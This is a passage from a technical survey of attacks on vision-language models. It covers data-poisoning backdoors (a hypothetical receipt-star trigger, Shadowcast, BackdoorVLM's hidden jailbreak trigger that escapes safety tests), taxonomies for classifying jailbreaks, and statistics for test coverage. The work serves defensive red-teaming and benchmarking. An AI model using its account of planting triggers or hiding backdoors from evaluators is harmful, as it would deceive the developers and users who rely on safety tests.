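where $q$ is the question, $I$ a receipt, $y$ the correct answer, $I_\tau$ a receipt with the star and $y_b$ the owner's answer. The developer computes a single sum and doesn't know that it has two parts. The first part rewards the model for reading receipts correctly. In the second, the merchants, dates and amounts vary, while the star is always there, so the model can lower the loss by linking the star to approval. On a receipt without a star, that link has no effect.

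Months later, the owner prints the star on his receipts. When an employee photographs one, the assistant approves the claim. The photo contains no instruction, and nobody optimized its pixels against the trained model. A model not trained on the owner's photos would treat the star as decoration.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

If a share $r$ of the images in a test contain the trigger, the model's measured accuracy is

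$$(1-r)\,A_{\text{clean}} + r\,A_{\text{trigger}}$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ and $A_{\text{trigger}}$ are its accuracy without and with the trigger. In an ordinary test, $r$ is practically zero. If one of 1,000 test receipts happened to have a similar star, the wrong answer would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points, and the tester would probably take it for a normal mistake.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark by researchers at Fudan University and two other universities, shows that a model with a working backdoor can score about the same on question answering as one whose backdoor failed. The team fine-tuned two open models on 20,000 clean examples plus a small number of poisoned ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 76.7 before fine-tuning and about 75.2 after, but the drop could come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the poison. Among the poisoned versions, two with image backdoors that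 worked at least 97% of the time scored 75.1, and two whose backdoors never worked scored 75.2 and 75.3.

A safety test can mislead if the model has a hidden backdoor. The original LLaVA complied with 35.6% of the benchmark's harmful requests. After fine-tuning planted a jailbreak backdoor triggered by a typed word, the model complied with 99.7% of the requests when the word was present and none when it was absent. The planted data included refusals of harmful requests without the word, so that the backdoor would respond only to the trigger. A tester who didn't know the word would have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model safer. The benchmark identifies compliance by an answer's opening words, so the 35.6% is approximate, but that can't explain such a large difference.

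### Shadowcast

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) adds altered photos to the training data with captions that still match what a person sees. In one example, it starts with a photo of Joe Biden and a caption about him, and uses the encoder attack described earlier, with a limit of 8/255, to give the photo nearly the same vectors as one of Donald Trump. The altered photo still looks like Biden, so there is no visible mismatch with the caption that a person checking the data might notice. The model receives Trump's vectors with Biden's name, and later calls Trump "Biden" in unaltered photos.

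The team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean examples plus varying numbers of poisoned ones. With 50 poisoned examples, equal to 1.4% of the clean data, the model gave the wrong name over 95% of the time. In a second task, it mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light 80% of the time. Thirty poisoned examples were enough for attack success rates above 60%. Scores on two standard benchmarks hardly changed.

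Xu and colleagues also made models describe junk food as healthy and video games as good for physical health. The clean model already praised the games for about half of the test images, so the second result should be compared with that baseline. Poisoned images made with other models generally still worked on LLaVA, though less well. JPEG compression of the training images stopped the attack in only one of the four tasks.

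Shadowcast's results may not extend far beyond this setting. *BackdoorVLM* used the method with 200 poisoned images to try to make two models call cars bananas, and it succeeded 0% of the time on both. The benchmark paper attributes this to Shadowcast being designed for similar concepts, such as two politicians. The clean data could also have contributed, because it included captions and questions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photos, and correctly described cars there would have counteracted the poison. Shadowcast also fine-tuned LLaVA with its vision encoder frozen. Training the encoder too would change the vectors that the attacker had matched, which might weaken the attack.

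### Success depends on the trigger

*BackdoorVLM* covers 12 attacks with triggers in the text, the image or both. The trained backdoors had five effects: giving a fixed refusal, adding a set sentence to the answer, complying with harmful requests, calling a car a banana, and describing any picture as the Mona Lisa. The table gives success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B when the trigger was present.

| Trigger | Poisoned share | Fixed refusal | Added sentence | Jailbreak | Car to banana | Mona Lisa |
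| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed nonsense word | 1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| Small patch of noise | 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.3% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| Small patch of noise | 5% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole image | 1% | 97.3% | 93.5% | 95.4% | 70.2% | 93.8% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole image | 5% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 77.8% | 98.1% |

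At 1%, the patch had almost no effect. Even its 32.3% success rate for jailbreaks was only about six points above the same model's rate without the patch. The cartoon worked well on LLaVA at 1%, but succeeded only 30% to 72% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Small differences in the table mean little, since *BackdoorVLM* gives figures up to seven points apart for what appears to be the same patch experiment.

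The team attributes the difference between the triggers to size, since the model can detect a large pattern from only part of it. Position may also matter, because the patch appeared in random places while the cartoon always covered the image in the same way. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), patches of 20 × 20 pixels in a fixed corner worked consistently in several colours and noise patterns, although they covered less than 0.8% of the image. Smaller patches worked less often. That attack, TrojVLM, also lets the attacker control how the model trains, not just some of the data. The restaurant owner's star most resembles the small patch, so 200 receipts might not be enough for him.

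Typed triggers were the most reliable, but the attacker must be able to type the secret word into the message, which an employee can do and the owner can't. The benchmark's trigger words appeared only in the typed instructions, so its results don't show whether a word printed on a receipt would work.

When an attack used a word and an image pattern together, the models mostly learned to respond to the word. On LLaVA, the word alone produced the fixed refusal 100% of the time for three such attacks, and the pattern alone never did. Adding training examples that paired only half of the trigger with a normal answer reduced this effect. For one of the attacks, VL-Trojan, the word alone then produced the refusal 9.3% of the time, and the full combination did so 98.8% of the time. A backdoor of this kind would be harder to find by trying suspicious words one at a time.

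*AttackVLA* (2025) similarly found that text triggers worked better than visual ones in models that control robots. Text triggers succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 46.2% for visual triggers. Using both together succeeded 58.4% of the time, so adding a visual trigger to a text one doesn't necessarily make the attack more effective.

It is unclear whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the data. The difference matters because 50 or 200 pictures are easy to contribute to a public collection, but one percent of the data behind a large commercial model would be far more. Xu and colleagues and *BackdoorVLM* both kept the amount of clean data fixed in their main experiments, so number and share rose together and their effects can't be separated. Both also fine-tuned small models, so the evidence applies most directly to a company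 that adapts an open model with outside data, as in the receipt example.

### Triggers without a visible mark

Some newer backdoors don't need a fixed pattern. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) uses a mismatch between the picture and the typed text as the trigger. The study tested this on three families of models, with one poisoned example for every 20 clean ones. A filter that searches images for strange patches would find nothing, because the picture and the text can each be ordinary. The attack resembles the cross-modal requests described earlier, except that the combination works only because the model was trained on poisoned examples.

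Jain and colleagues describe a 2025 attack by Yin and others that activates when the model discusses a particular object or concept. The attacker doesn't have to insert a trigger into anyone's input, but innocent users would activate the attack regularly, so someone is more likely to notice it.

*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a backdoor that lets the attacker choose the output after training. The model learns a general rule for turning a trigger into an output, whereas most backdoors connect one trigger to one fixed behaviour. Triggers that never appeared in training therefore also work, so a developer who removed the known triggers from the training data would still not know which ones to expect later. The poisoned LLaVA performed about as well as a clean one on two standard benchmarks, and the triggers had no such effect on a clean model.

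These attacks fit poorly into the ATLAS definitions. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* describes a weakness that an inserted trigger activates later, and *Insert Backdoor Trigger* requires someone to add a "perceptual trigger" to the input. That describes the owner's star well, but not Shadowcast, where a user asks the poisoned model about an ordinary photo of Trump and nobody inserts a trigger.

### Whether to list them beside input attacks

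Several catalogues include attacks on training. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* covers both data poisoning and attacks on finished models. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, treat backdoors as a way to jailbreak a model at the training stage. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 11 target training, and one of these also counts as a jailbreak because its backdoor breaks safety rules.

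The first reason to include these attacks is that their triggers arrive through the model's input. The owner's star reaches the assistant the same way as his printed instruction, and the employee who submits the receipt can't tell which attack she is part of. If the assistant approves a false claim, an investigator who has only a list of input attacks might spend weeks looking for hidden text. Jain and colleagues add that these attacks can stay dormant, escape evaluation and affect everyone who uses the model. Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives poisoned training data as an example of how an attacker keeps access to a system.

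Other catalogues leave out hidden triggers because an outsider can't test for them properly. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, exclude them from the MLCommons taxonomy to keep its tests controlled and reproducible. This is reasonable, because a tester with only the interface can't try every possible trigger or plant one of her own. If she stamps a star on a receipt and the assistant answers normally, she has learned only that this star isn't a trigger.

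The success rates also mean different things. For a backdoor, the overall chance of success is roughly

$$P(\text{data enter training}) \times P(\text{backdoor forms} \mid \text{data enter}) \times P(\text{trigger works} \mid \text{backdoor forms})$$

Success rates in benchmarks such as *BackdoorVLM* assume that the model has already been poisoned, because the researchers poison it themselves. A jailbreak rate measured on a commercial model doesn't depend on that assumption. If a catalogue lists a backdoor's 99% success rate next to a jailbreak's 15%, readers may conclude that backdoors are the greater danger to the product they use, even though the 99% was measured on a model poisoned in a laboratory.

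If a catalogue leaves out attacks on training data, a model that resists every listed attack may appear secure even though nobody has examined its training data, and nothing prompts a company that buys the model to ask where the data came from. Maple and colleagues state this exclusion openly, which helps readers of the full document, but people who see only the score can easily miss it.

It seems better to list training attacks and state in each entry what a tester needs, such as the training data or the ability to train a copy of the model. The results should stay separate from those for input attacks. The company with the expense assistant could run such a test by adding a star and a harmless fixed answer to 1% of its receipts, training a copy of the assistant on them, and seeing whether its data checks or acceptance tests detect the change. This would measure how well the company protects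 its training, which is the part of the risk it can control.

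## How attacks are sorted and new ones placed

Catalogues mostly sort attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage of the system, the type of input or the mechanism. The choice matters to a company that tests its expense assistant against planted training data, printed instructions and spoken commands, because results reported by category only show differences between those categories. The table sorts attacks on the assistant in all four ways.

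| Attack | Goal | Stage | Input type | Mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner prints a line telling the assistant to record a higher total | Control | Input | Image | Readable text |
| The owner plays the same instruction over a loudspeaker | Control | Input | Sound | Spoken words |
| The employee photographs her refused request for forging advice | Harmful answer | Input | Image | Readable text |
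| The employee types that request and attaches a computed image | Harmful answer | Encoder and language model | Text and image | Adversarial perturbation |
| The owner plants receipts with a blue star in the training data | Lasting fault | Training | Image | Learned trigger |

Each column groups the attacks differently. The owner's printed line belongs with his announcement if the company sorts by goal, and with the employee's photographed request if it sorts by mechanism.

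### Sorting by goal

Jain and colleagues sort attacks on multimodal models by goal in their survey, because the same attack can appear in several media and sorting by medium would separate related attacks.

| Family | What the attacker wants | Subtypes | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity | A wrong answer to an ordinary question | Changes to the signal; reusable patches and patterns; manipulation of internal representations | 20 |
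| Safety and jailbreak | A prohibited answer | Through one kind of input; through several combined; universal triggers | 21 |
| Control and injection | Obedience to the attacker's instructions | Prompt injection; manipulation of system instructions; injection through tools, retrieved documents or agents | 14 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | A lasting fault from training | Poisoned data; backdoors; poisoned fine-tuning or shared components | 11 |

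The numbers add up to 66 because Jain and colleagues put one of the 65 studies in two families.

Sorting attacks by goal shows what the victim could lose, which helps a company decide which attacks matter to it. It helps little in choosing defences, because the jailbreak family includes both computed images, which JPEG compression sometimes disables, and plainly spoken requests, which compression doesn't affect.

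The goal can also be hard to determine. Jain and colleagues describe *Agent Smith* as jailbreaking a large population of agents, but they list it under control and injection. They list a 2023 attack by Shayegani and others under integrity, although they say it steers models towards harmful responses. The first placement can be justified because *Agent Smith* takes over what agents do, and the second because the attack manipulates the encoder's vectors. But manipulating vectors is a technique, so the goal alone doesn't seem to have determined the second attack's category.

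The jailbreak subtypes have a similar problem. Two depend on how many kinds of input an attack uses, while the third depends on whether the attack works for many different requests. One attack in the survey optimises an image and a text together so that the pair works for many requests. It fits two subtypes, but Jain and colleagues list it as a universal trigger, so a reader who looked only at the subtype for combined inputs would miss it.

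### Sorting by stage or input type

Attacks can be sorted by the stage they target as data moves through the system. One version has four stages: the input, the encoder, the generator (the language model that writes the answer) and the output. This helps a company decide who should fix a problem. If it uses a public vision encoder, for instance, it can look up every attack on encoders and ask whether that encoder is vulnerable.

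Many attacks span more than one stage, however. A perturbation computed through the whole model enters with the input, changes the encoder's vectors and takes effect in the generator. *Chameleon* uses the model's answers to refine an image, so it could go under input or output. Resizing happens between the input and the encoder, and the four stages describe only a running system, so they leave out training.

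Adding training as a fifth stage would fix the last problem but cause another. Maple and colleagues accept that lists organised by component or development phase help engineering teams divide up the work. But they object that such lists put jailbreak prompts next to poisoned training data, although the two need different tests, so it becomes unclear which weakness a result measures.

Input type is the simplest sorting principle to apply. A company whose assistant accepts photos but not sound can skip every audio attack. Sorting this way also shows which inputs few studies cover. In the survey by Jain and colleagues, 58 studies involve images or video and 9 involve audio, but only 4 specifically target video and only 7 use no visual input.

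These numbers measure researchers' attention, not danger. They also lag behind the field, because the survey includes only peer-reviewed work in English. The lag probably affects audio and video most, since much of the research on them is recent.

Jain and colleagues rejected sorting by input type because it separates related attacks. The owner's printed line and his announcement would be in different chapters, and a tester might treat them as unrelated problems. Cross-modal attacks would need their own chapter or entries in several.

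### The MLCommons taxonomy

The MLCommons taxonomy, which Maple and colleagues published in February 2026 as the basis for a later benchmark, sorts jailbreaks by mechanism. It covers single prompts from an ordinary user who has no access to the model's weights. It excludes attacks spread over several turns, attacks in other languages, poisoned training data, flaws in the surrounding software, and instructions that arrive through uploaded files or tools. The owner's receipt is out of scope, even if a program first converts it to plain text, because the instruction comes from a third party.

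The taxonomy in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) has four families, each with two categories, and 17 leaves below those categories.

| Family | What the attacker changes | Categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation | Spelling or wording, while the meaning stays the same | Plain edits; edits designed for reuse |
| Encoding abuse | The form in which the text is written | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas, such as a rigid data format |
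| Overt carriers | The rules or role that the prompt openly gives the model | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | The arrangement of the prompt's parts | Misleading context; assembly from fragments |

Six requirements guided the design. For each, Maple and colleagues describe what goes wrong in a benchmark without it.

| Requirement | Problem it prevents |
| --- | --- |
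| R1. Cover only single prompts sent to a finished model | Nobody can tell whether a failure came from the prompt or from something else, such as poisoned training data |
| R2. Sort the top level by mechanism | A broad class such as "policy evasion" combines encoding tricks with rewording, so nobody knows which defence failed |
| R3. Put each prompt in exactly one leaf | A prompt counts twice and makes coverage look better than it is |
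| R4. Use one criterion for each split | One branch depends on intent and the next on format, so a new attack fits both |
| R5. Support each category with prompts that testers can run | Categories stay too abstract to test |
| R6. Cover all the main families | A benchmark tests mostly role-play and misses attacks behind many real failures |

By Maple and colleagues' count, none of eight earlier classifications of prompt attacks meets more than three of these requirements, while their own meets all six. That is unsurprising, since they wrote the requirements and also did the judging. The comparison is good evidence that the older schemes weren't built for benchmarks, but it doesn't show much about their value for other purposes. Maple and colleagues left out the OWASP, NIST and Cisco schemes because those weren't built for benchmarks either, but still recommend them for audits and risk management.

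It is also doubtful whether the taxonomy fully meets R3. Its rules for splitting categories are supposed to depend only on what a labeller can observe in the prompt. But within the perturbation family, plain edits are made by hand for one prompt, while reusable edits come from automated rewriting or repeated testing. Both categories include paraphrases, and a person and a program could write the same one, so a labeller who has only the prompt can't tell which category it belongs in. MLCommons can classify its own test prompts because it knows how it made them, but a company labelling suspicious messages from its users usually doesn't know how they were written.

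### Two meanings of "mechanism"

*Guarding the Guardrails*, by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, also sorts jailbreaks by mechanism, but into seven families instead of four. They are impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning.

The two schemes group attacks differently. Giarrusso and colleagues put role-play and harmless-looking context in the same family, while MLCommons puts role-play under overt carriers and misleading context under composition. MLCommons also puts requests split into fragments under composition, but Giarrusso and colleagues count them as cognitive overload.

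The disagreement arises partly because "mechanism" can mean how an attacker builds the prompt or what the prompt does to the model. MLCommons tries to use only the first meaning. Giarrusso and colleagues partly use the second, since "cognitive overload" is a theory about why an attack works.

It seems safer to sort image attacks by how attackers build them, because the reasons they succeed are often disputed, as they are for CS-DJ. The label "request divided among several pictures" would be accurate for that attack even if its inventors are wrong that it works by distraction.

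People who move between schemes can also misread labels. "Typographical authority simulation" in *Guarding the Guardrails* means typing a request in capitals or adding similar cues to make it seem like an order. It is unrelated to typographic attacks on vision-language models.

### The evidence behind the tree

Maple and colleagues classified reusable types of attack rather than individual prompts. They searched four databases of research papers. They also searched lists that practitioners keep on GitHub, because several influential jailbreaks from 2023 to 2025 circulated among practitioners before anyone published a paper on them. The search covered 2015 to 2025, and each query combined a term for the model, such as "LLM", with terms for an attack and for safety or security. A source had to be in English and describe an attack in enough detail to classify it. The team excluded attacks that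 needed several turns and work that dealt only with defences.

None of the example search terms refers to images, sound or video. That is reasonable for a taxonomy of text prompts, but it means the four families reflect what people do with text and may not cover the main ways to attack a model through a picture.

The working group could also admit a well-known attack by consensus if the press covered it widely, practitioners adopted it quickly or a standards body took an interest. This is awkward, because Maple and colleagues criticise other collections for relying too much on well-publicised jailbreaks. But they record these sources separately, so a reader can check how much those sources influenced the result.

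The team first drafted the four families from existing knowledge, then placed every collected attack in the draft. If an attack fitted two leaves or none, they tried to sharpen the definitions before they split or merged any categories. After each change they placed all the attacks again. They stopped when the tree met five conditions:

- It needed no new branch at the top.
- No category needed splitting or merging.
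- No two categories described the same mechanism.
- Every category had at least one real attack.
- Every collected attack fitted exactly one leaf.

The tree also had to stay small and clear enough for testers to use.

The last condition, unique placement, is less demanding than it sounds, because the taxonomy leaves prompts that combine techniques without a clearly dominant one for future versions. Any tree can meet this condition if its makers can exclude whatever fits two leaves. Such exclusions do little harm in a text benchmark whose makers choose the attacks. But they could leave out a lot of attacks on vision-language models, many of which change the wording, the picture and the pixels together.

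When MLCommons announced the taxonomy, it said that extending it to combined text and images was a priority, and the paper has a section on applying the taxonomy to vision-language models. However, the benchmark that Maple and colleagues published in October uses the taxonomy unchanged and does not cover combined text and images.

### Where to put HADES

HADES, a jailbreak from 2024, is a good test of the one-leaf rule. It combines text, a generated picture and a computed perturbation in one image file. It is easy to sort by goal, since it is meant to elicit harmful answers, but harder to sort by mechanism. By analogy with the four MLCommons families, it would belong to three. Moving words into a picture resembles encoding abuse, the generated picture adds context as composition does, and the perturbation resembles the strings that attackers find by automated search, which are in the perturbation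 family.

MLCommons would put an attack that combines several mechanisms under the dominant one, if there is one. Each attack then counts only once, so the category counts add up to the total and a benchmark can choose the same number of attacks from each category. Results from different years also stay comparable as long as the categories keep their meaning.

The obvious way to find the dominant mechanism is to remove one part at a time. If the full attack succeeds at rate $s$, and at rate $s_{-i}$ without part $i$, that part's contribution is

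$$c_i = s - s_{-i}$$

The part with the largest contribution is dominant. The following rates are invented to show what can go wrong.

| Version of the attack | Success on an open model | Success on a closed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three parts | 80% | 40% |
| Without the text in the image | 70% | 15% |
| Without the generated picture | 65% | 30% |
| Without the perturbation | 45% | 40% |

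The perturbation is dominant on the open model, where it contributes 35 points, but it contributes nothing on the closed model, where the text is dominant with 25 points. This reversal is plausible because computed jailbreak images often fail on models other than the one they were made for. The same file would then need a different leaf for each model, which violates R3. The method also fails if two parts can replace each other, because removing either one would change little and both would seem unimportant.

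A fixed order of priority would avoid these problems. For example, any attack with a computed perturbation could go under perturbations, whatever else it contains. Two labellers would then agree without running an experiment. But someone looking up attacks that use text in images would not find HADES, even for models where the text accounts for most of the attack's success.

Giving an attack several labels records the techniques it combines. Giarrusso and colleagues did this with 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. Each conversation had about three adversarial prompts on average, and the team labelled it with the techniques it contained. Multiple labels suit conversations because a student might begin with role-play and later disguise a word. They also let researchers find out which techniques people combine and whether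 the combinations work better.

Giving an attack several labels, though, makes a category's success rate hard to interpret. If HADES succeeds, the success counts for all three of its labels, even if the part of the attack behind one of them contributed nothing. A tester could also run HADES alone and claim to have covered three entries, which is the inflated coverage that R3 is meant to prevent.

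The remaining option is to describe each attack on separate axes, with one question for each. Jain and colleagues do this to a limited extent, since they record the attacker's knowledge separately from the goal. HADES might have this record:

| Question | Answer for HADES |
| --- | --- |
| What does the attacker want? | A harmful answer |
| Does the image contain readable text that carries the request? | Yes |
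| Does the image depict the harmful subject? | Yes |
| Did someone compute pixel changes against a model? | Yes |
| What access does the attacker need? | A model's weights, for the perturbation only |

Each question is easier than choosing a dominant mechanism, and a new combination of known parts needs no new category. Maple and colleagues considered independent axes and chose a single tree because it makes placement and reporting simpler. They have a point. With four goals, three levels of knowledge and three yes-or-no questions about the image, there are already

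$$4 \times 3 \times 2^3 = 96$$

possible records. Most would have no known attack, and a tester couldn't sample them evenly. A newly invented technique might also require another question, which someone would then have to answer for all the older attacks.

Separate axes still seem the best basis for a catalogue of attacks on vision-language models, because the parts of these attacks combine freely. A benchmark that needs to count each attack once can apply a fixed order of priority to the attack's record to assign it a single leaf category. But a tester can't tell from either the record or the leaf which part caused a success. To find out for HADES, the tester would have to run all eight combinations of its three parts, including the plain request with none of them.

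How an attack is sorted also depends on whether the label applies to each prompt or to the attack as a whole. In February, Maple and colleagues required each prompt to have one leaf, while the October benchmark gives one leaf to each implemented attack. The two rules give the same result for most attacks, but not for IDEATOR, whose image-text pairs can rely on different mechanisms.

### Measuring agreement between labellers

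Clear definitions should lead two people to file the same attack in the same place. The simplest measure is how often they agree, but two people who chose labels at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The first labeller puts a share $a_k$ of the attacks in category $k$, and the second puts a share $b_k$ in it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

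Suppose two testers sort attacks into four families, and both use the families for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the attacks. By chance they would agree on

$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30$$

of them. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is $(0.80 - 0.30)/(1 - 0.30) \approx 0.71$, so they achieved about 71% of the possible improvement over chance.

The same 80% agreement can be no better than chance in a less balanced collection. If there are only two categories and both testers call 90% of the attacks typographic, chance agreement is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Kappa is then about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Collections of image attacks could easily be this unbalanced, because text in images is easy to produce. A catalogue that reports only percentage agreement might therefore hide that its testers never agree on the rarer attacks.

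Kappa also depends on the level of the tree. Two people who choose the same leaf always choose the same family, so agreement on the 17 leaves can't exceed agreement on the four families. With separate axes, each question has its own kappa. If two people agree 90% of the time on each of three questions, and their disagreements are independent, their complete records match only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time.

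Maple and colleagues cite high agreement between annotators as one reason for R3. The reliability of 0.88 reported in the October benchmark measures how consistently nine people judged whether 40 model responses were unsafe. It isn't evidence that the same people would put an attack in the same leaf, and Maple and colleagues give no figure for that task.

A small test would be enough to measure how consistently people apply a catalogue's categories. Two people who didn't write the definitions could each classify the same 100 unfamiliar attacks. A table of their disagreements would show which categories people confuse. In AATMF, they would probably confuse Visual Adversarial Examples with Malicious Image Patches. The sample should include hard cases like HADES, because agreement on easy ones is weak evidence that the definitions are clear. Even a high kappa would only show that people apply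 the categories consistently, and the categories could still be useless for choosing a defence.

### Adding an attack nobody has classified

When an attack fits nowhere in the tree, even after small changes to the definitions, Maple and colleagues state what is new about it and propose a branch for it. They then look for other attacks that use the same trick, add the branch temporarily and classify the whole collection again. They keep the branch only if it explains something the old tree didn't and still describes how the attacker manipulates the prompt.

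*TempJail*, which optimises when subtitles appear in a video and how long they stay, shows how this might work in a multimodal catalogue. Its new element is timing. A search for related attacks could find harmful clips that fit between the frames a model samples. Both attacks depend on timing, but the subtitles have to reach the model, while the clips have to fall outside the sampled frames. They count as "the same trick" only if the team describes it broadly, which would give the branch two examples instead of one.

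Requiring further examples keeps the tree from filling up with one-off attacks, but the first attack of a new kind may have to wait until someone invents a second. This delay is acceptable for a benchmark, though testers who use a catalogue for ideas would want to know about the attack at once. A catalogue could list it as provisional in the meantime.

Maple and colleagues also want to add new leaves without moving old attacks, so that results from different years stay comparable. This works when a new leaf contains only attacks that had no place before, but often a new leaf divides an old one. Suppose a catalogue has one leaf for readable text in images and later adds another for text that appears only after resizing. If the older resizing attacks stay where they are, identical attacks will have different labels. Moving them would change the old leaf's success rate even though no model has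 changed. A catalogue could avoid the confusion by keeping both labels, each with its version number.

### What "complete" can mean

A catalogue is complete relative to a collection of attacks if every attack in the collection has a place in it, though no catalogue can include attacks that nobody has invented. MLCommons's stopping rules test for this completeness, except for the combined prompts that MLCommons sets aside.

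The collection can also give a rough idea of what is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species they haven't yet found, gives

$$P(\text{next attack needs a new leaf}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of attacks collected and $n_1$ the number of leaves with exactly one attack. If a catalogue has 200 attacks and six of its leaves contain only one, about 3% of the next attacks should need a new leaf.

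This estimate assumes that future attacks come from the same source as past ones. Attackers have a reason to look for new methods when developers block their current ones, so the true share is probably higher. Banning leaves with a single example would lower the estimate further without making the catalogue more complete.

The result also depends on how finely the catalogue divides attacks. A scheme with two categories, computed images and all other attacks, would never need a third, but it would give a tester almost no ideas. MLCommons rules out such catch-all categories, which keeps its entries specific but means its taxonomy can turn out to be incomplete.

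A claim of completeness is therefore only useful with a date and a scope. Readers can check a claim like "Every single-prompt text jailbreak we collected up to 2025 has a leaf" by looking for a counterexample. HADES dates from 2024 but wouldn't be a counterexample, because it needs an image.

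## How test coverage of a catalogue is measured

A catalogue can have a place for every known attack, and a company that tests against it may still try only a few of them. Coverage is the share of a catalogue's entries that a test exercises:

$$C = \frac{\text{entries tested}}{\text{entries listed}}$$

Suppose a company tests its expense assistant with 10,000 attack prompts, all of them examples of 8 entries in a catalogue of 20. Coverage is the share of entries tested, so it is 8/20, or 40%, and it would still be 40% with a million prompts. The extra prompts would make the results for those 8 entries more precise, but the company would learn nothing about the other 12. A second tester who tries 50 prompts on each of the 20 entries reaches 100% coverage with 1,000 prompts.

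The percentage also depends on the catalogue. If the company tests only photos of written instructions, some from the restaurant owner and some from the employee, it covers two of the three forms of prompt injection in ATLAS, or 67%. In AATMF's chapter on images, sound and video, the same photos may cover only Image-Based Prompt Injection, which is 1 of 17 entries, or 6%. A report of coverage should therefore give the catalogue's name and version.

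### From a list to a grid

An entry such as indirect prompt injection can arrive in a photo or a voice message, and it can lead to a false payment or a leak of bank details. A test that tried it once, in one photo, would count it as covered. A grid with one axis each for mechanism, input type and hazard makes these gaps visible:

$$C_{\text{grid}} = \frac{\text{cells tested}}{\text{cells that are possible}}$$

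A catalogue with 20 mechanisms, 4 input types and 10 hazards gives a grid of 800 cells, one for each combination. Some combinations are impossible, such as pixel changes in a sound recording. If 500 cells remain and a company tests 8 mechanisms only in images and only for 5 hazards, it fills 40 of them. The company has then tested 40% of the mechanisms in the catalogue but only 8% of the possible combinations.

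Few testers can fill 500 cells. A less demanding goal, common in software testing, is to cover every pair of values from different dimensions at least once. If all 800 cells were possible, 200 well-chosen ones would be enough, because the 20 mechanisms and 10 hazards form 200 pairs, and the four input types can be distributed so that each also occurs with every mechanism and every hazard. Such a test can miss a failure that occurs only with one particular combination of mechanism, hazard and input type.

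The formula also treats all cells as equally important, but a company may worry more about false payments than rude answers. The company could weight the cells to reflect this, but it could also choose weights that make its coverage look better. If it also published the unweighted figure, readers could see how much the weights changed the result.

MLCommons used a simpler grid for its first jailbreak benchmark, v0.5, with hazards along one side and attack types along the other. Maple and colleagues treat these two dimensions as independent, and test results show why both are needed. In the tests on PHANTOM by Gallivanone and colleagues, BAP, the attack that changes picture and text together, succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro on 74% of cybersecurity requests and 24% of those about ethical and social risks. Testing only one of these hazards would give a poor idea of how well the attack works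 on the other.

### How many tries a cell needs

Suppose the company tries 30 prompts in one cell and none succeeds. If each had an independent chance $p$ of success, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^{30}$. For a true rate of 10%, this is

$$0.9^{30} \approx 4.2\%$$

so a weakness of that size would escape the test about once in 24 times. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, no success in 30 tries only rules out rates above about 9.5%. In general, the limit after $n$ failures is close to $3/n$, which means 300 tries to get it down to 1%. Filling all 500 cells with 30 tries each would take 15,000 prompts, and an attacker who can retry would still have a good chance in any cell with a rate of 5%.

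Gallivanone and colleagues used 20 attacks per subcategory of harm for each method. Even if all 20 fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, so results for a single subcategory can't show that a model is safe in it. Their broader categories give tighter limits because they include more attacks. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 resisted all 80 MML attacks in the content and cultural safety category, so the plausible maximum success rate there is 3.7%.

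That limit assumes independent tries, and MML's typed instructions follow one template. A model that recognises the template may refuse all 80 prompts for the same reason, and answer as soon as someone rewrites it. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tries by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of tries per template and $\rho$ the correlation between their results. With three templates of ten tries each and a correlation of 0.5, 30 tries are worth

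$$\frac{30}{1+9\times 0.5} \approx 5.5$$

independent ones. No success in so few would leave rates above 40% possible. Ten new templates would therefore improve a test more than a thousand new requests in an old one.

### How the mix of attacks moves a score

As with jailbreaks and injections, a single success rate for several attack types depends on each type's share of the test prompts. If photographed requests succeed against a model 60% of the time and computed images 10% of the time, the overall rate is 50% when photographed requests make up 80% of the prompts and 20% when they make up 20%.

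The same thing can happen with whole attack methods. The first five rows below are success rates from Gallivanone and colleagues for two successive Claude models, and the last three are simple averages of those rates.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BAP | 8% | 44% |
| IDEATOR | 9% | 33% |
| MML | 56% | 3% |
| FC-Attack | 71% | 63% |
| CS-DJ | 78% | 75% |
| All five | 44% | 43% |
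| BAP and IDEATOR only | 8% | 38% |
| MML and FC-Attack only | 64% | 33% |

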